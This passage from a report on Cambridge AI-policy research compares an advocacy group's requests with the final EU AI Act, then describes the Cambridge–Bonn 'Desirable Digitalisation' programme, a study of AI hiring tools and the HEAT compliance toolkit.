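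| Settle who is responsible for adapted general-purpose systems | Article 28: does not mention them | Articles 25 and 53: the adapting company becomes the provider, and the original developer must supply information | Adopted |
| Deal with companies that play down their use of AI | No specific rule | Article 6: a provider that considers its Annex III system low-risk must document why and register it | Partly adopted |
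| Let the AI Board propose changes to the annexes | Article 58: advice on implementation only | Article 66: the Board may give recommendations on reviews and on changes the Commission is preparing | Partly adopted |
| Set dates for reviewing the law | Article 84: Annex III every year, the whole law every four years after a first report | Article 112: similar | Already in the draft |
| Involve the Board and civil society in technical specifications | Article 41: consult expert bodies. Article 58: the Board may give opinions | Articles 41 and 67: also consult a forum that includes civil society | Partly adopted |
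| Name red-teaming and bounties | Article 15: neither | Article 15: neither. Article 55 and Annex XI: adversarial testing of the most powerful models, with red-teaming as an example | Partly adopted |
| Create an anonymous incident database | Article 62: providers report serious incidents to authorities | Article 73: the same basic duty, with no shared database | Not adopted |
| Let the Commission update Annex VIII | Articles 60 and 73: no | Articles 71 and 97: no | Not adopted |
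| Open more channels for complaints | No right to complain | Articles 85 and 87: anyone may complain to an authority, and whistleblowers have protection | Adopted |
| Put experts in monitoring and assessment on the Board | Article 57: national regulators, with experts as occasional guests | Article 68: a separate panel of independent scientists | Partly adopted |

The final Act includes two of the thirteen requests in full and six in part. One was already in the draft, and lawmakers left out the other four. Some of the partial matches are weak. Article 6, for example, creates a written record when companies play down their use of AI, but it also gives them a new reason to do so, because an Annex III system can now avoid the requirements if it doesn't materially influence a decision.

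The group had the least success with its central request. The final Article 7 still has both tests, so the Commission could not use it to add either of the imaginary assistants. Parliament and the Council did add one relevant use to Annex III, covering systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The Act would now cover a company that built the second assistant to win votes, but probably not one whose assistant swayed opinion by accident.

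Adding a new area would require a new law. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for the first report on whether to add an area. The draft gave the Commission indefinite power to add uses within the existing areas, but Article 97 now limits that power to five years, until August 2029, with automatic renewal unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The group did better on general-purpose AI, which has its own chapter in the final Act. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on their models, according to the list of annexes from EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for weaknesses, report serious incidents, and assess "systemic" risks, including risks to society as a whole. The Act presumes that a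 model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Two of the six partial matches, on societal harm and red-teaming, come from this chapter.

### The Act in December 2026

The Act became law on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, listed in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024). The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The requirements for the uses in Annex III were due to follow on 2 August 2026.

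Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery is now 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same law added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

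More than five years after the group sent its feedback, which was mostly about the high-risk requirements, companies still do not have to meet those requirements. The delay supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's emphasis on standards, since the high-risk rules were hard to apply without them.

### Did the group influence the law?

Clarke and colleagues mentioned "many useful discussions" with the Commission, including a presentation at the 2020 assembly of the AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for people interested in AI policy. Belfield argued for regulation in the press, and told the news service Science|Business that the EU had a chance to "set standards for the entire world", according to CSER. Neither the discussions nor the press comments show that an official or a member of parliament changed the text because of the group's advice.

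The matches in the table do not show it either, because many organisations wanted the same things. The Commission received about 300 responses to the draft. The Future of Life Institute also asked for rules on general-purpose AI and attention to societal harm, but it had funded work at CSER, so its requests and Cambridge's may not have been independent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted duties for the developers of general-purpose systems and a way for affected people to complain.

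The general-purpose chapter also has a more obvious cause, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A year earlier, the Council of the European Union presidency's compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), would have left general-purpose systems outside the law until someone gave them a regulated purpose. Governments had begun to reconsider during 2022, but after ChatGPT's release millions of people were using such a system and politicians could hardly ignore it. The group deserves credit for raising the problem early, whether or not anyone in Brussels acted on its warning.

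The wording of the law is a better test, because the group proposed exact sentences for several articles. Lawmakers left out its paragraph on Annex VIII and its sentences for Article 15 on red-teaming and on "specification, assurance and alignment". The closest match is in the preamble, which explains the law but is not binding. The group had suggested mechanisms that stop a system from operating when its inputs or outputs leave a "safe" range, and recital 75 of the final Act gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its own operation outside "predetermined boundaries". The two are strikingly similar, but engineers have built machines that shut down in this way for decades, so the idea could have come from elsewhere.

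## The "Desirable Digitalisation" programme with the University of Bonn

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, CFI began a research programme on the values the law was meant to protect. In February 2022 the Universities of Cambridge and Bonn announced "Desirable Digitalisation: Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures", with €3.8 million over five years from Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation. Cave led the programme at CFI, and the philosopher Markus Gabriel led it at Bonn, where he directs the Center for Science and Thought, which connects philosophy and the natural sciences.

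Stiftung Mercator funds projects on European democracy, the social effects of digital technology and climate change, according to the Desirable Digitalisation website. Carla Hustedt, who directs the foundation's Centre for Digital Society, wanted researchers from different disciplines and countries to work with business and civil society.

The programme was due to start in April 2022 with a core team of seventeen researchers, according to the University of Bonn's *Stiftung Mercator awards €3.8 Million to the Universities of Bonn and Cambridge*. The grant comes to €760,000 a year, or about €45,000 per researcher before any spending on conferences and visitors. That probably did not cover seventeen full-time salaries, so some of the team must have had other funding.

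The work had three strands. The Bonn team would study how different cultures' ideas of the human shape what they want from technology. The Cambridge team would study how past injustices affect today's technology and people's rights. Both teams would work with the AI industry on design and education. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who runs Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab, led Bonn's share of the work. The other partner organisation was Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which puts officials in touch with researchers.

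The programme held its formal kick-off in Bonn on 23 September 2022, five months after the planned start. Mona Neubauer, a minister in the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, spoke about judging AI by democratic values, and Cave and van Wynsberghe joined a panel with Catherine Miller of the European AI Fund. Gabriel, van Wynsberghe and CFI's Kanta Dihal then presented three approaches to the subject. In the afternoon the research fellows gave short talks on topics including ageism, racism against Asian people and the history of mathematics, according to Desirable Digitalisation.

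### Whose idea of the human?

The European Commission wanted AI to be "human-centric", which roughly means that it should serve people and respect their rights. But people can share that aim and still disagree about what serves them. If a robot lets an elderly woman go on living alone, one family may think it protects her dignity, while another may think that leaving her with a machine takes her dignity away.

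Gabriel took an anthropological approach, asking what people take a human being to be. He argued that AI systems, and the way companies sell them, change how people behave and see themselves. A designer therefore cannot rely on a fixed account of what humans are like, because the product may change the people it is designed for.

Dihal took an intersectional approach, which looks at how disadvantages such as racism, sexism and ageism combine, because their combined effect can be worse than each one suggests. For example, a hiring tool tested on four groups of equal size might shortlist 30% of black women, 70% of black men, 70% of white women and 30% of white men. Women and men would each have a 50% success rate overall, as would black and white applicants, so separate tests for sexism and racism would show no disparity.

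Van Wynsberghe spoke about sustainable AI. Training and running a model takes electricity and hardware, although words like "cloud" make this easy to forget. Her idea of sustainability also covered social, economic and technological concerns. She wanted ethicists to be permanent members of the teams that design AI systems, so that they could object before a company had spent its money.

These approaches can conflict. In remarks the University of Bonn published, Gabriel said that new technologies challenge people's idea of themselves "irrespective of our specific cultural world-views", while Dihal stressed that different groups want different things from technology. Both can be right, since people may face the same question and answer it differently, but the difference matters when someone has to write a rule. The EU can reasonably ask every company to respect the same rights if values are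 universal, but if they vary between cultures, it may be imposing a European answer on everyone else. Yet if each culture decides for itself, a government could dismiss equal treatment of women as a foreign idea.

Justice can also conflict with protecting the environment. A speech recogniser that works in hundreds of small languages is fairer than one that works only in English, but it may need more data, training and electricity. A designer who counts both fairness and low energy use as "sustainability" still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

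### Hiring tools that claim to ignore race and gender

Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, two of the fellows at the kick-off, published a study seventeen days later that applied ideas like Dihal's to real products. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) looked at three companies that sold AI for job interviews, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview. Retorio and myInterview analysed videos of candidates and scored their personalities on five traits, including conscientiousness and extroversion. HireVue had stopped using video analysis by then and used keywords instead.

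Drage and Mackereth studied how the companies advertised their software. They did not test the software itself, which was mostly secret. They searched the three websites, 1,275 pages in all, and the companies' white papers for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender". They then read the matching passages closely to see how the companies used these words and what they assumed.

The companies said they could remove race and gender from the assessment and so make hiring fairer. Drage and Mackereth made four arguments against this:

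- Race and gender are not separate facts that a program can delete like a phone number. They affect a person's experience and the way other people judge that person's voice and behaviour.
- An employer that buys a tool to increase diversity may use it as an excuse not to fix a workplace that drives people away.
- The software does not simply read a personality from a face. It applies somebody's prior judgement of what, say, enthusiasm looks like, much as earlier pseudosciences claimed to find character in facial features.
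- The tools help to create the "ideal candidate" they claim to find. Applicants learn to perform for the software, and a system that learns from past hiring tends to prefer people who resemble the existing staff.

The third argument has the best evidence. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting had tested Retorio's software and found that an actor scored lower for conscientiousness when wearing glasses, while another test subject scored much higher with a bookshelf in the background. These results cast doubt on whether the scores measured personality at all, though, as Drage and Mackereth acknowledged, they did not prove that the software was racially biased.

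Retorio said it compared the average scores of different groups and would adjust its data if it found significant gaps. That could stop one group from scoring lower overall, but it would not make the scores meaningful. If a bookshelf raised scores equally in every group, the averages would match even though the bookshelf still affected the scores.

Drage and Mackereth also worked with six computer science students on the "Personality Machine", a simplified tool that rates photographs for the same five traits and gives different results when a photograph's brightness is changed. One of the students told the University of Cambridge that it was a "toy version" of the models they believed companies used. It therefore shows how such a system can fail, but not how often commercial ones do.

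BBC News went further than the study in headlining Chris Vallance's article *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*. Drage and Mackereth had not compared who got jobs with and without the software, or measured the tools against human interviewers, who have biases of their own. They accepted that AI might help some employers to recruit a more diverse workforce. Their study is a good reason to distrust the tools' advertising, but it does not show whether an employer would hire more fairly without them.

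None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly. Hayfa Mohdzaini of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a professional body for HR staff, came closest to replying. She told the BBC that AI could increase diversity by filtering a larger pool of candidates, but could also miss good people if its rules or data were poor. Her institute's research suggested that only 8% of employers used AI to select candidates. The study had cited a survey of 500 organisations in five countries in which 24% used AI for recruitment, a broader category than selection.

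Drage and Mackereth belonged to the Bonn programme, and Cave commented on a draft of their study, but the study was not a product of the programme. They stated that they did the research during a fellowship funded by Christina Gaw, and did not mention Stiftung Mercator.

### What came of the 2022 promises

The February 2022 announcement promised a series of conferences, to be held every two years from early 2023. The English text called them "biannual", but the German version makes the interval clear. The first, *Many Worlds of AI*, took place at Jesus College, Cambridge, from 26 to 28 April 2023, and people could also attend online.

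The conference took up the dispute about universal values. According to the Center for Science and Thought's *Many Worlds of AI*, AI guidelines seem to agree about fairness and transparency, but this apparent agreement hides wide disagreement about what the words mean, and the guidelines may leave out values that matter elsewhere. The organisers also warned against treating cultures as separate and unchanging. They wanted to learn from different worldviews without favouring any one.

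The universities had also promised to work with teams in Asia and Africa. The conference had twenty panels, including ones on African AI, the Middle East and North Africa, Bangladesh and China. Ashoka University in India and the Berggruen Center China each helped organise a panel. The programme therefore brought in people from outside Europe, although a panel is a much smaller commitment than joint research.

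Bonn has hosted visiting professors, as promised. The Center for Science and Thought's *Desirable Digitalisation* page lists nine, including Maurizio Ferraris, Neda Atanasoski and Monojit Choudhury. Each comes for one or two semesters to teach and do research, and gives a public lecture each semester.

The programme's publications are harder to count because its researchers had several funders. The book *Imagining AI*, about how people in different countries see intelligent machines, was launched at the conference, but that isn't evidence that Mercator paid for the research. The funding is clearer for two 2025 papers about the programme's most practical result, a toolkit for complying with the AI Act.

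That toolkit came from the design strand. In 2022 the universities said they would develop "design and education principles" with the AI industry. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence now calls these "resources", which better describes what they made.

### A toolkit for the AI Act

The High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit (HEAT) is a free web application for companies, particularly small and medium-sized ones, that build high-risk systems. Ammagamma, an Italian AI company, contacted CFI about a compliance tool in late 2022, when CFI was already planning one. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two teams met online every week for about a year and a half. They also consulted an advisory board of lawyers, engineers, disability advocates and others, which sent 177 comments on the prototype.

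The toolkit has seven sections, called "spaces" because a team should keep returning to them instead of ticking each one off. The examples in the table are for an imaginary company that makes CV-sorting software.

| Space | What the team does | Example for the CV software |
|---|---|---|
| Business, team, principles | Examines its own aims and members, and justifies using AI | Explains why the software would be better than a human reader |
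| Impact, risk, mitigation | Identifies possible harms and plans how to reduce them | Considers who might wrongly lose an interview |
| Stakeholder engagement | Involves the people the system affects | Pays job seekers to criticise an early design |
| User-centred design | Makes the system clear and accessible, with a way to seek redress | Lets a rejected applicant challenge the result |
| Data governance | Documents its data and compliance with privacy law | Checks whose CVs are missing from the data |
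| Model governance | Documents training and chooses measures of fairness | Compares shortlisting rates for combinations of race and gender |
| Evaluation and care | Monitors the system after release and handles complaints | Investigates a run of complaints from older applicants |

Each task begins with an explanation of its purpose and its connection to the Act, followed by instructions. Most tasks also have a form to fill in. The team can download its answers as a PDF and use them as compliance records or to prepare for an audit. CFI had also planned a section where companies could publish their completed documents for citizens to read, according to its *In-depth EU AI Toolkit*. Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues mention the PDF but not the public section when they describe the finished version.

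Much of HEAT's advice goes beyond the EU AI Act. The Act is written for companies that have already decided to build an AI system, while HEAT's first step is to consider whether to build one. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that chose not to make a recommendation engine for a gambling product. HEAT also covers environmental damage and consultation with outsiders, both of which the Act leaves to voluntary codes. It advises companies to accept complaints directly, whereas the Act gives people a right to complain to a public authority.

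Hollanek and colleagues based these additions on feminist, anti-racist and disability scholarship because they thought words such as "bias" and "harm" were too vague to guide engineers. Some companies will see this as politics added to a legal form. HEAT separates legal duties from optional material, so they can skip the optional parts. Still, interpreting the law through one ethical tradition fits awkwardly with the conference's aim of not favouring a single worldview. The best defence is that any company has to interpret "fairness" somehow, and Hollanek and colleagues are at least open about their choice.

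The team tested HEAT with three groups in August and September 2024: three executives from a small AI company, 17 staff from a multinational telecoms company and 54 people on a master's programme for AI ethics practitioners. The programme may have been CFI's own MSt, but the published account does not name it. Participants found the toolkit easy to navigate and suggested connecting it to ordinary project-management software. Several asked whether finishing every task would make them fully compliant, so the team added a page explaining what users could expect.

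These sessions tested whether people could use the toolkit, not whether it made their products safer or fairer. Hollanek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that HEAT was "already in use", but did not say how many people used it or name any company that had used it on a real product. They listed testing on real cases as future work. They said they had worked with an industry partner from the start because companies rarely use AI ethics toolkits.

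Another risk created by the partnership is that the application may not be maintained. During the project, a global consultancy bought Ammagamma (the Italian co-authors now give Accenture as their employer) and took over the application's maintenance. It plans to sell customised private copies to its clients while keeping the main version free. Mercator's five years of funding end in spring 2027, about eight months before the requirements for Annex III systems are due to apply. When companies need the toolkit, its upkeep will probably depend on whether the consultancy still finds it profitable. The toolkit's licence lets anyone reuse and adapt its text, so the advice could outlast the application.
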